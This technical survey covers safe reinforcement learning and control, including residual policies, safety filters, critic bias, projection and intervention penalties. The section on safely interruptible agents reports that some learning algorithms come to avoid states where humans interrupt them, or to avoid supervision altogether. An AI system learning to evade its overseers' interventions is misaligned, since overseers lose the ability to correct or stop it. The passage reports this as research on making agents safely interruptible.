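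Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, apply a limit of this general kind to a six-joint robot arm. A conventional controller plans the arm's motion, and an observer estimates disturbing forces and compensates for them. The learned policy corrects for whatever the observer misses, such as friction and fast vibrations. Kim and colleagues derive a hard, state-dependent limit on the policy's output from a stability analysis of the conventional controller. The analysis guarantees that the tracking error stays within a known range for any policy output. On the real arm, the policy reduced tracking error by 27.8%, and by 38.0% when the base vibrated in a way the policy had not encountered in training. These figures measure the benefit of the learned correction, but not how much greater that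 benefit could have been without the limit.

A more general approach from control theory lets the policy range over all stabilising controllers and no others. For linear systems, the Youla parametrisation makes this possible. As *React to Surprises* (2025) explains, it starts from one stabilising controller and expresses every other through a stable system Q, which the designer can choose freely. A common version runs a model of the machine alongside the real one and subtracts the predicted motion from the measured motion. With a perfect model, the difference comes only from outside disturbances. Q turns this difference into an extra control signal, and because Q's output does not affect its input, Q adds no feedback loop that could become unstable.

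In the one-dimensional example, with −5x still as the starting controller, a disturbance moves the state from 0 to 1. If Q responds with a push of 2.586e^(−1.414t), the state follows e^(−1.414t), exactly as it would under the best policy. Q, the learned part, cancels the excess gain but cannot destabilise the loop.

This works for some nonlinear systems too. *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (2024) characterises all the controllers that keep an already stable system stable, and uses neural networks to search among them. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (2026) combines a linear controller with learnable nonlinear dynamics, and guarantees stability only near the target. Both approaches avoid the dilemma, as long as the designer has a stabilising controller and a good model. If the model is wrong, the difference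 between predicted and measured motion depends partly on the controller's actions. This brings back the feedback loop, and stability then depends on the size of the model error.

### Delay, noise and chatter

The cost formula assumes perfect sensors and instant actuators. Real hardware penalises gain more heavily. If the push in ẋ = x − kx arrives late, the loop stays stable only while the delay is shorter than

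arccos(1/k) / √(k² − 1)

Adding the term while leaving the policy unchanged raises the gain from its best value of 2.414 to 7.414 and reduces the delay the loop can tolerate from 0.52 to 0.20 seconds. The controller also multiplies random noise in the measurement of x by the gain, so the same noise makes the variance of the state about twice as large at 7.414 as at 2.414.

Errors in the policy's output can have a similar effect. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots that learn by copying demonstrations and output target positions, as in the experiments of Bronars and colleagues. Random errors in the target position produce a position error with variance σ²s/(2d), where s is the stiffness, d is the damping and σ² is the strength of the random errors. Raising the stiffness therefore increases the variance unless the damping rises at least in proportion.

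More damping did not always help on real hardware. When Bronars and colleagues moved policies trained by reinforcement learning from simulation to a real arm, the controllers that were both stiff and heavily damped performed worst, mainly because the arm oscillated rapidly. The same controllers were stable when they followed smooth commands, so the oscillation came from the loop between policy and controller. Seo's formula does not cover this case because it assumes that errors are independent from one moment to the next, which is not true when a policy reacts to its own previous mistakes. Sending commands less often gave the arm more time to settle, and across all the gains tested, the share of runs that ended in jitter fell from 21.8% at 100 commands a second to 5.0% at 10.

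The extreme case is a term that switches direction abruptly, like the −δ̄ sgn(x) used in adaptive control. If the switch comes T seconds late, the state overshoots by roughly δ̄T, then overshoots again on the way back. This repeated overshoot is called chatter, and its size is proportional to the bound δ̄. IEEE's *Sliding Mode Control* warns that chatter can excite fast dynamics missing from the model, waste energy and wear out machinery.

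The usual remedy is a boundary layer. Within a distance Φ of the target, the controller replaces sgn(x) with x/Φ, so the push passes smoothly through zero. The error bound then guarantees only that the state comes within Φ of the target. The gain inside the layer is δ̄/Φ, so reducing Φ to improve accuracy with the same δ̄ raises the gain and brings back the problems with delay and noise.

Another remedy is to adapt the gain, which avoids the need to know δ̄ in advance. For ẋ = δ + u, where δ is an unknown error no larger than δ̄, apply u = −K̂ sgn(x) and let the gain grow according to dK̂/dt = γ|x|, where γ is a positive constant. With

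L = ½x² + (K̂ − δ̄)²/(2γ)

we get L̇ = xδ − δ̄|x|, which is never positive. The bound δ̄ appears in the proof but not in the controller. The drawback is that K̂ can never fall. A policy makes its largest errors early in training, so the gain grows to suit the untrained policy and stays high after the policy has improved. Measurement noise pushes it up further. The designer can let the gain decay slowly, at the price of exact convergence. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* takes this route: the gain of the learned correction has an upper limit and fades unless performance stays poor, so the machine eventually returns to its original behaviour.

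### Using the strong term only where the network fails

The need for a strong term varies from place to place. A neural network may be accurate where it has enough capacity and data, and badly wrong elsewhere. Sanner and Slotine (1992), in *Gaussian networks for direct adaptive control*, built a controller around this difference, well before the design of Vamvoudakis and colleagues. Sanner and Slotine (1993), in *Stable adaptive neural network controller*, the patent on the scheme, give a full account of it. The controller follows a planned path while a network learns the unknown part of the machine's dynamics. Its output is

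u = u_fb + (1 − m(x))u_net + m(x)u_rob

Here u_fb is ordinary feedback on the tracking error and is always on. The network supplies u_net, and u_rob is a strong robust term with a boundary layer. The weight m(x) is 0 in the normal operating range and 1 outside a slightly larger region. It changes smoothly in between to prevent chatter at the border.

Outside the larger region, the network's estimate may have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. The controller therefore neither uses nor trains the network there, so that the network and the robust term do not work against each other. The robust term is off inside the normal range because it relies on crude upper bounds and would probably use a lot of force.

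In Sanner and Slotine's first simulation, the machine has two state variables and the network has 2,201 nodes. The designer assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics never exceeds 20, and estimates that the trained network would be accurate to within 0.001 in the normal range. Without the network, the robust term needs a gain of 20.001, about 20,000 times the estimated error of the trained network. The term's boundary layer is 0.0002 wide, so the gain inside the layer is about 100,000. Sanner and Slotine acknowledge that such a thin layer could excite fast dynamics missing from the model, and that the designer may have to accept less accuracy.

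Over the first five seconds, the largest tracking error was ten times smaller with the network than with only the feedback and robust terms. In a second simulation, where the effect of the push varied with the state, it was about three times smaller. Without the network, the machine sometimes drifted out of the normal range and triggered the robust term at full strength, so learning reduced the need for that term.

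In *Stable Adaptive Neurocontrollers for Spacecraft and Space Robots*, Sanner later applied the scheme to turning a simulated spacecraft. He notes that the upper bounds behind the robust term can be "quite loose". A loose bound does no harm while the term is off, and in this example the term was never needed. The simulation therefore shows that the robust term did not interfere with learning, but it does not test whether the term would have brought the spacecraft back.

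The scheme resolves the dilemma by changing the control according to where the state is. The strong term is absent in the normal range, and the network has no influence outside the larger region, so the network cannot cancel the strong term in either place. The designer must know in advance where the network will be accurate and how large the unknown dynamics can be elsewhere. The network's nodes lie on a grid, so their number grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

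Sanner and Slotine could choose a normal range that contained the planned path. A policy that learns from reward has no planned path, and the route with the highest reward may lead outside the range. The policy could not learn to follow such a route, because its output has no effect there.

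## Deciding what the learner records when its action is changed

Sanner and Slotine stopped training the network wherever the robust term had control. Most learning controllers keep training while a correction acts, so the designer has to decide whether the training data should record the action the policy proposed or the one the machine received.

Suppose a task lasts one step, the reward is −(u − 1)², where u is the executed action, and the controller adds −2 to whatever the policy proposes. The best executed action is 1, so the best proposal is 3. A critic that learns from executed actions correctly estimates the reward as Q(u) = −(u − 1)². But if the designer then updates the policy as if its proposal went straight to the machine, the policy learns to propose 1, which maximises Q. The machine then receives 1 − 2 = −1, and the reward is −4.

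The designer can fix this by evaluating the critic at a − 2 when updating the policy, or by recording proposals throughout, in which case the critic learns −(a − 3)². Either way, the policy settles at 3.

| Critic learns from | Policy update | Proposal learned | Reward with the term | Reward if the term is later removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed actions | ignores the term | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Executed actions | allows for the term | 3 | 0 | −4 |
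| Proposed actions | uses proposals too | 3 | 0 | −4 |

The last column shows that the mismatch in the first row is not always a mistake. If the correction is applied only during training, the designer wants a policy that does not account for it.

The two consistent methods differ when the correction changes. If the added term weakens from −2 to −1, a critic trained on executed actions is still right, and the policy only has to move from 3 to 2. A critic trained on proposals still puts the peak at 3, which now gives a reward of −1, and the old data are now misleading. However, if executed actions are recorded, the designer must work out how the executed action depends on the proposal. This is easy for an added constant but harder for a projection, where the slope can be zero.

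### How a correction misleads the critic

The critic of Vamvoudakis and colleagues learns from executed actions, through a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

H(x, u | V) = ∇V(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) + ρ(x, u)

This is the rate at which V changes plus the rate at which the system runs up cost. If V is the true value function and u is the best action, the two cancel and H is zero. For other actions H is generally positive. On the spring it works out as

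H(x, u | V) = (u + gx₂)²

which is the squared distance between the executed push and the best one. If the policy is already perfect and the controller adds a correction c, then H = c².

Training adjusts the critic's weights to bring H, computed with the estimate V̂ in place of V, as close to zero as possible on every sample. With an added term, even the true V leaves a remainder of c², so training moves the critic away from V to compensate. The proof by Vamvoudakis and colleagues treats this remainder as zero. Osinenko and colleagues conclude that the critic's error can only be expected to stay within a bound that depends on how good the executed actions are, rather than shrink exponentially to zero as the original paper claimed.

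The critic's estimate can still be useful. If one fixed controller produced all the data, the critic would estimate the cost of running that controller with the added term included. It would be a mistake to treat this as the cost of the best policy. When the data come from many stages of training, each with its own corrections, the estimate may not match the cost of any single controller.

Osinenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result that allows for the remainder. It covers systems with random disturbances. Write θ̃ for the error in the critic's weights, α for the learning rate and ε for a measure of how varied the data are. Then the average squared error satisfies

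E‖θ̃(t)‖² ≤ e^(−αεt)‖θ̃(0)‖² + D · sup √(E‖θ̃(τ)‖²)

where sup takes the largest value up to time t. The first term fades and the second does not, so the error stays bounded but need not vanish. The proof gives D = MCX̄/2. Here M is the number of samples in each update, X̄ bounds the typical squared distance from the target, and C bounds the Hamiltonian and the approximation error relative to that squared distance. A larger correction means a larger C. The proof also loses a factor of ε in one of its integrals. Restoring it gives D = MCX̄/(2ε), so data with little variety loosen the bound as well as slowing the decay.

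The theorem assumes that the system is already stable, meaning that the average fourth power of the state's distance from the target stays bounded forever. Osinenko and colleagues leave open how the designer achieves this. If the designer uses an added term, that term may also enlarge C. The theorem also requires the policy to do nothing at the target, the costs to grow no faster than the square of the distance, and the data to stay varied.

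### Why fast stabilisation leaves little to learn from

The requirement for varied data conflicts with stability. The critic is a weighted sum of known functions, V̂ = θᵀφ(x), so each measurement gives one linear equation for the weights:

ωᵀθ = −ρ, where ω = ∇φ(x)(f(x) + g(x)u)

The vector ω holds the rates at which the known functions change. A critic with N weights needs N independent equations. If the machine is at rest, ω is zero and the equation becomes 0 = 0.

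Persistence of excitation is the formal requirement that the equations keep coming. Vamvoudakis and colleagues state it as

β₁I ≤ ∫ ω(τ)ω(τ)ᵀ dτ ≤ β₂I

where the integral runs from t to t + T, β₁, β₂ and T are positive constants, and the condition must hold for every t. The lower bound means that ω must cover every independent direction within every window of length T, for as long as learning continues. A controller that brings the machine to rest and keeps it there violates this condition.

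The one-dimensional system ẋ = x + u shows how a stronger stabilising term can make the critic learn less. The state starts at x = 1, and the critic has a single weight, trained by the rule of Vamvoudakis and colleagues with current data only and their learning rate of 10. The rule divides by (ω² + 1)² to limit the effect of large signals. Under the best gain, 2.414, 21% of the critic's initial error is left when the state comes to rest. Adding −5x to the control raises the gain to 7.414, and 68% is left. In each case the error is relative to the true cost of the controller in use. The stronger feedback produces larger signals at first, but the rule scales them down, and they die out before the critic has learned much.

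Vamvoudakis and colleagues avoid this problem by storing measurements. Each update uses the current sample and k stored ones, all evaluated with the latest weights. Once the stored vectors ω include N linearly independent ones, the critic can keep learning from them even when the machine is not moving. The controller can check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix, whereas no one can verify in advance that a nonlinear system will stay excited indefinitely. Because the store starts empty, they add an oscillating signal to the control during the first second.

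Vamvoudakis and colleagues compared this method with the same rule without stored data on the Van der Pol oscillator. With stored data, the weights settled in about 5 seconds. Without it, they injected many high-amplitude sine waves, and the weights took about 20 seconds to settle. With fewer and weaker sine waves, the weights settled quickly but at the wrong values. Vamvoudakis and colleagues say that the weights got stuck in a local minimum, but the critic's error is quadratic in the weights, so it cannot have separate local minima. Their other explanation, that the state reached zero too early and ω vanished before the weights reached the right values, is more convincing.

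No formula exists for the best policy of this oscillator with a limited actuator, so the "optimal" weights in the plots are the ones that the stored-data method found. The experiment shows that the stored-data method settles faster and that strong excitation leads to the same answer, but it does not independently check that the answer is right.

Storing data also makes it more important to record the right action. The controller computes each stored ω from the action, so it has to store the executed action, including the added term and any exploration signal. Those executed actions were not optimal. On the spring, an exploration push of 0.5 on top of the best policy leaves a remainder of 0.25 in that sample's equation, and the sample stays in the store long after exploration stops.

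### Hiding the correction from the update

If the designer knows f and g, as Vamvoudakis and colleagues assume, they can put the policy's own action π(x) into both ω and ρ in the critic's equation, instead of the action that the machine received. The measured state is then only the point at which they evaluate the equation. The critic learns what the policy would cost without the correction. This works only if the policy is stable without the correction, because otherwise that cost may be infinite.

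Engineers in adaptive flight control worked out a similar method for cases where an actuator's physical limit, rather than a deliberate correction, changes the action. An adaptive autopilot compares the aircraft's response with a reference model, a simulation of the desired response, and a neural network adapts to reduce the difference. When a control surface reaches its limit, the aircraft falls behind the reference. The network then adapts as if its model of the aircraft were wrong, which moves it in the wrong direction.

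Pseudo-control hedging removes the lag from the training signal. Let r be the reference position, x the aircraft's position and e = r − x the tracking error. The reference calls for an acceleration d, and the autopilot demands

ν = d + k₁e + k₂ė − n

where n is the network's estimate of the model error Δ. Suppose the actuator delivers h less acceleration than the autopilot demands, so that ẍ = ν − h + Δ. If the reference carries on with r̈ = d, the tracking error follows

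ë = −k₁e − k₂ė + (n − Δ) + h

and the network cannot distinguish h from an error in its own estimate. Hedging subtracts the shortfall from the reference as well, r̈ = d − h, and h drops out:

ë = −k₁e − k₂ė + (n − Δ)

If the autopilot demands an acceleration of 5 and the control surface can produce only 3, the reference acceleration drops by 2. The remaining error is the part the network can correct.

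The method needs an estimate of the actuators' positions. According to *Neural network adaptive control of systems with input saturation*, the adaptation can correct for errors in that estimate, and all signals in the loop stay bounded under the conditions of its theorem. Johnson and Calise (2003), in *Limited Authority Adaptive Flight Control for Reusable Launch Vehicles*, apply the idea to actuator speed limits, internal actuator dynamics and time delay.

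The same subtraction would work for a safety correction, since the equations do not depend on why the executed action differs from the demanded one. Hedging protects the learning but does not improve the aircraft's performance. It slows the reference when the aircraft lags, so the aircraft reaches its intended path late, and if the actuator is too weak to stabilise the aircraft, a well-trained network won't help. The method also needs a reference model. A policy that learns from reward has no planned response to adjust, so the designer has to remove the correction from the estimate of future reward instead.

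### Learning as if interruptions will stop

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked what a learner should record when a human sometimes takes over. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which earns more reward. Because it often rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in on half of its trips outside. The interrupted trips earn nothing, so the robot may learn to stay inside, although nobody wanted to change its task.

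They call a learner safely interruptible if its policy converges to the best policy for a world without further interruptions. Whether this happens depends on one term in the update. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, they move the estimate towards these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
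Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next executed action

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best action will follow, even when a different one does. Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, so interruptions affect its estimates.

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example with γ = 0.5 to prove the difference. The learner can earn 0.9 a step by staying in the first state, for a total value of 1.8, or 1 a step by taking a route through the second state, for a total value of 2. Interruptions occur only in the second state, where they force an action that earns nothing. If they happen at least half of the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the first state, while Q-learning still learns the route. Sarsa can be repaired by drawing a′ from the learner's own policy instead of using the action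 that the interruption forced.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that on-policy algorithms can ignore corrections too. They analyse a general setting in which any rule may change the policy's chosen action before it is executed. The repaired Sarsa is on-policy, but it converges to the best policy for a world without the rule. So does Q-learning, which is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Ordinary Sarsa takes the rule into account in later steps and so favours states where the rule interferes less. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that receive the most reward, favour any policy that avoids a costly correction, whether by avoiding supervision or by proposing actions that do not trigger it. This partly answers a question that Orseau and Armstrong left open,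 whether every algorithm that searches directly over policies can easily be made safely interruptible.

The result for Q-learning depends on recording executed actions. If the designer records proposals instead, the rule becomes part of the environment and Q-learning finds the best policy under it, as in the last row of the opening table. Oh and colleagues (2025) use this arrangement in their proof that a perfect filter does not reduce final performance. With executed actions, Q-learning produces the result in the first row, proposing 1 and receiving −4 for as long as the added term remains. The mismatch that makes it safely interruptible also caused the failure in the one-step example. Langlois and Everitt point out that a learner that ignores changes to its actions will also fail to avoid damage to its own motors.

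The theorem also suits safety filters badly because it requires some interruptions to be skipped. Q-learning converges only if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, so Orseau and Armstrong cap the probability of interruption below 1 and let the cap rise slowly towards 1, for example as 1 − 1/log t. After a million steps, this schedule still skips about 7% of the interruptions that the operator calls for. That may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for a filter that keeps a car on the road.

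If the filter blocks certain actions every time, the learner never executes them and their value estimates stay at their starting values. Where a starting value is too high, the policy keeps proposing the blocked action, and the max in the target passes the error back to earlier states. More data collected under the same filter will not correct the error. In a 2026 cart-pole experiment by Cao and colleagues, overrides levelled off while the critic's error rose, which shows that persistent overrides can be a practical problem too.

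### Folding past corrections into the policy

Instead of ignoring the filter's corrections, the learner can adopt them. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, start from a filter based on a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. The filter looks for the smallest correction that satisfies

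h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(current state)

where η is between 0 and 1. The state may then approach the edge of the safe set but cannot cross it. The filter has a rough model of the machine, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process learns what the rough model leaves out, along with how uncertain it is.

Cheng and colleagues object that with an ordinary filter, each update starts from a policy that never ran. Suppose a learned driving policy outputs an action that would hit an obstacle, and the filter steers the car around it. The next policy should be a variation on the driving that took place, but the algorithm varies the policy that would have caused the crash.

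Their method, RL-CBF, therefore adds up three parts. In training round k the executed action is

u_k = a_k + (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_(k−1)) + c_k

where a_k is the output of the current policy, the bracket holds the corrections from all earlier rounds, and c_k is the new correction that the filter makes to everything before it. If the policy first proposes 4 where the safe limit is 2, the filter contributes −2. In the next round that −2 belongs to the proposal, so a policy that still outputs 4 now proposes 2, and the learner explores around a safe action. The filter has to correct only what is still unsafe.

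Computing the bracketed sum exactly would mean keeping every old policy and solving every old filter problem again at each step, so Cheng and colleagues train a second neural network to approximate it. The safety guarantee still holds because the current filter checks the total. With high probability, the state stays in the safe set if the filter can always find a suitable correction, and in a somewhat larger set if the filter sometimes falls slightly short. A second guarantee limits how much performance can fall from one round to the next when a standard algorithm called TRPO updates the policy. This guarantee holds for the exact sum but may fail for the approximation.

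They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright, using a rough model that overstated its mass and length by 40%. The pendulum never left the safe range. Under the first policy, the filter held it near the edge of that range, and by the last round the filter's correction was zero. In a second test, the learner drove the fourth of five cars in a line and the filter kept the cars at least 2 metres apart. No run with the filter broke this limit, whereas almost every run without it had collisions, even late in training. With TRPO, the method also learned faster and reached a higher reward. With DDPG, another common algorithm, the cars stayed safe but the policy never became good.

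These experiments compare RL-CBF with learners that had no filter, but not with the simpler arrangement that Cheng and colleagues criticise, in which a filter acts but its corrections are not carried over. They therefore show that a filtered learner can be safer and faster than an unfiltered one, but not how much of the gain comes from folding in the corrections. If the designer keeps a perfect filter, the theorem of Oh and colleagues suggests that folding mainly improves speed. Folding has a clearer purpose if the designer plans to remove the filter, but the second network then has to stay because it holds part of what the controller has learned.

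### Penalising the intervention and ending the episode

A more direct way to prepare a policy to run without the filter is to penalise it for every intervention. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does this with a method called SAILR. When the policy proposes an action that is too dangerous, a backup controller takes over and brings the machine to safety. The learner records the proposed action, a reward of −1 and the end of the episode. It does not record what the backup controller does afterwards, so those actions can neither earn reward for the policy nor distort the critic's estimates.

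The rule for intervening compares two risks. Let R(s, a) be the estimated chance of failure if the machine takes action a and the backup controller acts from then on, with later failures counting for less. The backup controller intervenes if

R(s, a) − R(s, backup action) > η

where η is a small threshold. Because the rule measures danger relative to the backup controller, it does not step in where the backup controller could do no better.

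Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the trained policy when it runs without the intervention rule. Suppose training gets within ε of the best score on the penalised task, and compare the result with any other policy π*. Then

loss of reward compared with π* ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε
chance of failure ≤ R₀ + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

P is the chance that π* would trigger an intervention, R₀ is the estimated risk of the backup controller from the starting state, and σ accounts for underestimates of risk. The first bound quantifies the performance lost to an overcautious rule, which arises because the learner cannot discover a good policy if the rule blocks its route.

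The bounds are demanding in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the most a policy can earn is 100. A 1% chance that π* triggers the rule allows a modest loss of 2, but a threshold of η = 0.01 adds 1 to the bound on the chance of failure, which makes that bound uninformative. The threshold therefore has to be zero or well below 0.01. The training error ε is also added in full to the bound on the chance of failure, so training that falls 1% short of the maximum reward has the same effect. The result is better as evidence that the method is designed to find the right policy than as a guarantee for any particular trained network.

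The argument also requires that whenever the rule blocks an action, another action in the same state would pass. Otherwise the policy may reach a state where it cannot avoid the penalty, and the reward it collects on the way can outweigh that penalty. The comparison with the backup controller guarantees a passing action for any η ≥ 0, provided the policy can also take the backup controller's actions.

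Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, which earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple rule that predicted the height one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe once it ran without the rule. They think the rule probably left some states with no permitted action. Rules based on planning several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe. Across all versions, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than methods that learn a safety constraint by trial and error, and its final reward was comparable to that of constrained policy optimisation, the best-known of those methods. On a simpler task with a moving point robot, SAILR did better on both safety and reward.

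SAILR keeps the task reward and adds the penalty to it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows why the task reward matters. It studies learners that receive −1 when a supervisor presses an emergency stop and 0 otherwise, with no other reward. In a simulated Moon landing, the supervisor stopped the lander if it descended too fast near the ground. A lander trained with an existing method that only avoids interventions learned to stay away from the ground, so it was never stopped but also never landed.

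Their remedy, RIFT, starts from an existing policy π₀ that encodes some knowledge of the task. It penalises interventions and, with an adjustable weight, departures from π₀. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if at least one policy can avoid interventions altogether, then as this weight shrinks to zero, RIFT chooses among such policies as if log π₀(a | s) were the reward for each action. Without π₀, the reward is zero everywhere, so nothing favours landing over hovering. RIFT succeeded in the simulated landing. It also coped with late reactions from supervisors, which made the older method perform worse.

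Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT only with programs as supervisors, not people. RIFT kept outperforming the older method when these programs randomly missed interventions or made needless ones. The starting policy also has to contain information that the interventions lack. When they trained one on interventions alone, it succeeded nearly half of the time, and further training with RIFT did not meaningfully improve it.

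## Projecting unsafe actions and repairing the lost gradient

SAILR deducts the same penalty for every blocked action, however far the action was from being safe. A projecting filter finds the nearest safe action, so it also measures that distance. Designers often need to use the distance as a training signal because projection removes part of the signal that the policy normally learns from.

### The nearest safe action

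For a proposal a in state x, the filter solves

minimise ½‖v − a‖² over v, subject to s(x, v) ≤ 0

and sends the solution u to the machine. The function s lists the safety constraints, and each entry is zero or negative when v is safe. If a is already safe, choosing v = a makes the distance zero. No other choice does as well, so u = a and the correction is zero.

If the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two safe actions is also safe, every unsafe action has exactly one nearest safe action. When the safe set is not convex, designers usually use a convex subset of it.

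The constraints can come from several kinds of safety analysis. A control barrier function, as in RL-CBF, gives a constraint that is linear in v for control-affine systems. A predictive filter checks that a backup plan could still keep the machine safe after the action. A robust invariant set is a region in which some controller can keep the machine despite disturbances, and the constraint is that every possible next state lies in that region.

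With a single linear constraint, pᵀv ≤ q, the projection has a formula:

u = a − p · max(0, pᵀa − q) / ‖p‖²

The max is zero for a safe proposal. For an unsafe one, the filter moves the action straight to the limit. With several constraints, it usually has to solve the problem numerically at every step.

### How two proposals become one

Suppose a machine has two motors and the only constraint is u₁ ≤ 1. The proposals (3, 0.5) and (1.2, 0.5) both become (1, 0.5), which is action aliasing in two dimensions. At both proposals, the slopes of the executed action with respect to the proposal form the matrix

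diag(0, 1)

which is the Jacobian of the projection. The first executed push does not respond to the proposal at all, and the second follows it exactly.

Let the reward be −u₁² − u₂², so that the best action is (0, 0). At the executed action (1, 0.5), the slopes of the reward are −2 and −1, so both pushes should be smaller. Multiplying by the Jacobian leaves 0 and −1. The policy therefore learns to reduce its second push to 0 but keeps proposing 3 for the first. The machine then executes (1, 0), and the reward is −1 instead of 0. Both slopes with respect to the proposed action are now zero, so a gradient method cannot improve the policy further.

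Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, examined whether projection disrupts learning. For linear constraints, they show that the projection's Jacobian is NNᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors parallel to the active constraints. At a corner where the constraints block every direction, the Jacobian is zero and the policy gets no signal. They also prove that an actor-critic that scores executed actions needs this Jacobian in its policy update. Without it, the gradient estimate is biased because it includes slopes in directions in which the executed action cannot move.

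Gros and colleagues found a different problem in Q-learning, where the learner picks the action with the lowest estimated cost and the filter then projects it to the nearest safe action, which may not be the best safe action. Suppose the cost is (u₁ − 2)² + (u₂ − u₁)² and u₁ can be at most 1. The best action without the limit is (2, 2), which projection turns into (1, 2), with a cost of 2. The best safe action is (1, 1), with a cost of 1. Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the lowest estimated cost among the safe actions directly. An actor-critic that includes the projection's Jacobian also finds the best safe action in this example, because the remaining gradient moves u₂ from 2 to 1. Losing the gradient for u₁ does no harm here, since the best safe value of u₁ is at the limit. The loss matters when the policy has to return from an unsafe proposal to an action inside the limit.

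### Putting the filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways of training with a projecting filter. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic scores proposals and has to learn the filter's effects from data. Or the designer can treat it as the last layer of the policy, so that the critic scores executed actions and the policy update differentiates through the projection. Write Φ(x, a) for the projection, θ for the policy's weights, J for the expected total reward and E for the average over the states visited. For a policy without randomness, the gradients are

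filter in the environment: ∇J = E[∇θπ(x) · ∇ₐQ(x, a)]
filter in the policy: ∇J = E[∇θπ(x) · ∇ₐΦ(x, a) · ∇ᵤQ(x, u)]

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable total reward is the same in both arrangements. The arrangements differ only in where the policy ends and the environment begins, and any safe policy is available in both.

One family of algorithms also produces exactly the same updates under both arrangements. These algorithms draw each proposal at random and learn a value for each state, but not for each action. They make a proposal more likely if the rewards that follow it are better than expected. The updates are the same because the algorithms never differentiate the critic or the filter with respect to the action.

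Deterministic policies do need those slopes, and aliasing affects the two arrangements differently. In the two-motor example with the best action at (0, 0), a critic that scores proposals should learn −a₁² − a₂² up to the limit and −1 − a₂² beyond it. A perfect critic would be flat in a₁ beyond the limit, but a neural network tends to round off the corner, which leaves a slope near the limit that may bring the policy back within it. When the filter is part of the policy, the critic's slope is multiplied by the filter's slope, which is exactly zero in a₁ beyond the limit, so the critic's errors cannot restore the gradient.

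Markgraf and colleagues illustrated both effects on a single state of a simulated quadrotor, where the best action was safe. They trained a critic for each arrangement and then updated the policy 50 times, but neither policy reached the best action. With the filter in the environment, the proposed actions never entered the safe set and would still have been suboptimal after projection.

The main experiments covered four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, steering a point robot to a goal past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used TD3, which has a deterministic policy, and A2C, which belongs to the family with identical updates. Each combination had seven training runs. A2C gave the same results in both arrangements, as the theory requires. With TD3, putting the filter in the policy was slightly better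 on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several runs failed to converge.

The rounded-off critic does not reliably provide a gradient, though. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, put a filter in the environment and trained policies to balance a pole on a cart. Four of their ten runs never learned, ending with returns between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the motor's range to a single action, and the critic's value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned. So much aliasing early in training left the critic with no slope to pass to the policy.

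### Penalising the distance

The squared size of the correction separates proposals that the filter has merged. With an adjustable weight w, the penalties for the two original proposals are

w‖(3, 0.5) − (1, 0.5)‖² = 4w
w‖(1.2, 0.5) − (1, 0.5)‖² = 0.04w

Reducing the first push now lowers the penalty, at a rate of 4w per unit when the proposal is 3 and 0.4w per unit when it is 1.2, so the policy again has a nonzero gradient to learn from.

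If the filter is part of the environment, the designer can subtract the penalty from the reward. The critic then predicts future penalties too, and the policy can learn to avoid states where the filter will act.

This does not work if the filter is part of the policy, because the zero in the Jacobian still blocks the critic's gradient. The usual remedy is a distance loss, which adds the penalty directly to the policy's training objective. This loss accounts only for the current action, and its gradient shrinks to zero at the boundary of the safe set, so the policy stops there even if the best action lies further inside. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a penalty critic, a second critic that predicts all future penalties from the proposed action. The policy follows the task critic's gradient through the projection and the penalty critic's gradient directly. In their single-state demonstrations,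 this moved the policy past the boundary into the interior of the safe set.

The table gives TD3's average total reward for each remedy, using the best of the four weights tried (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2). Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
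| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

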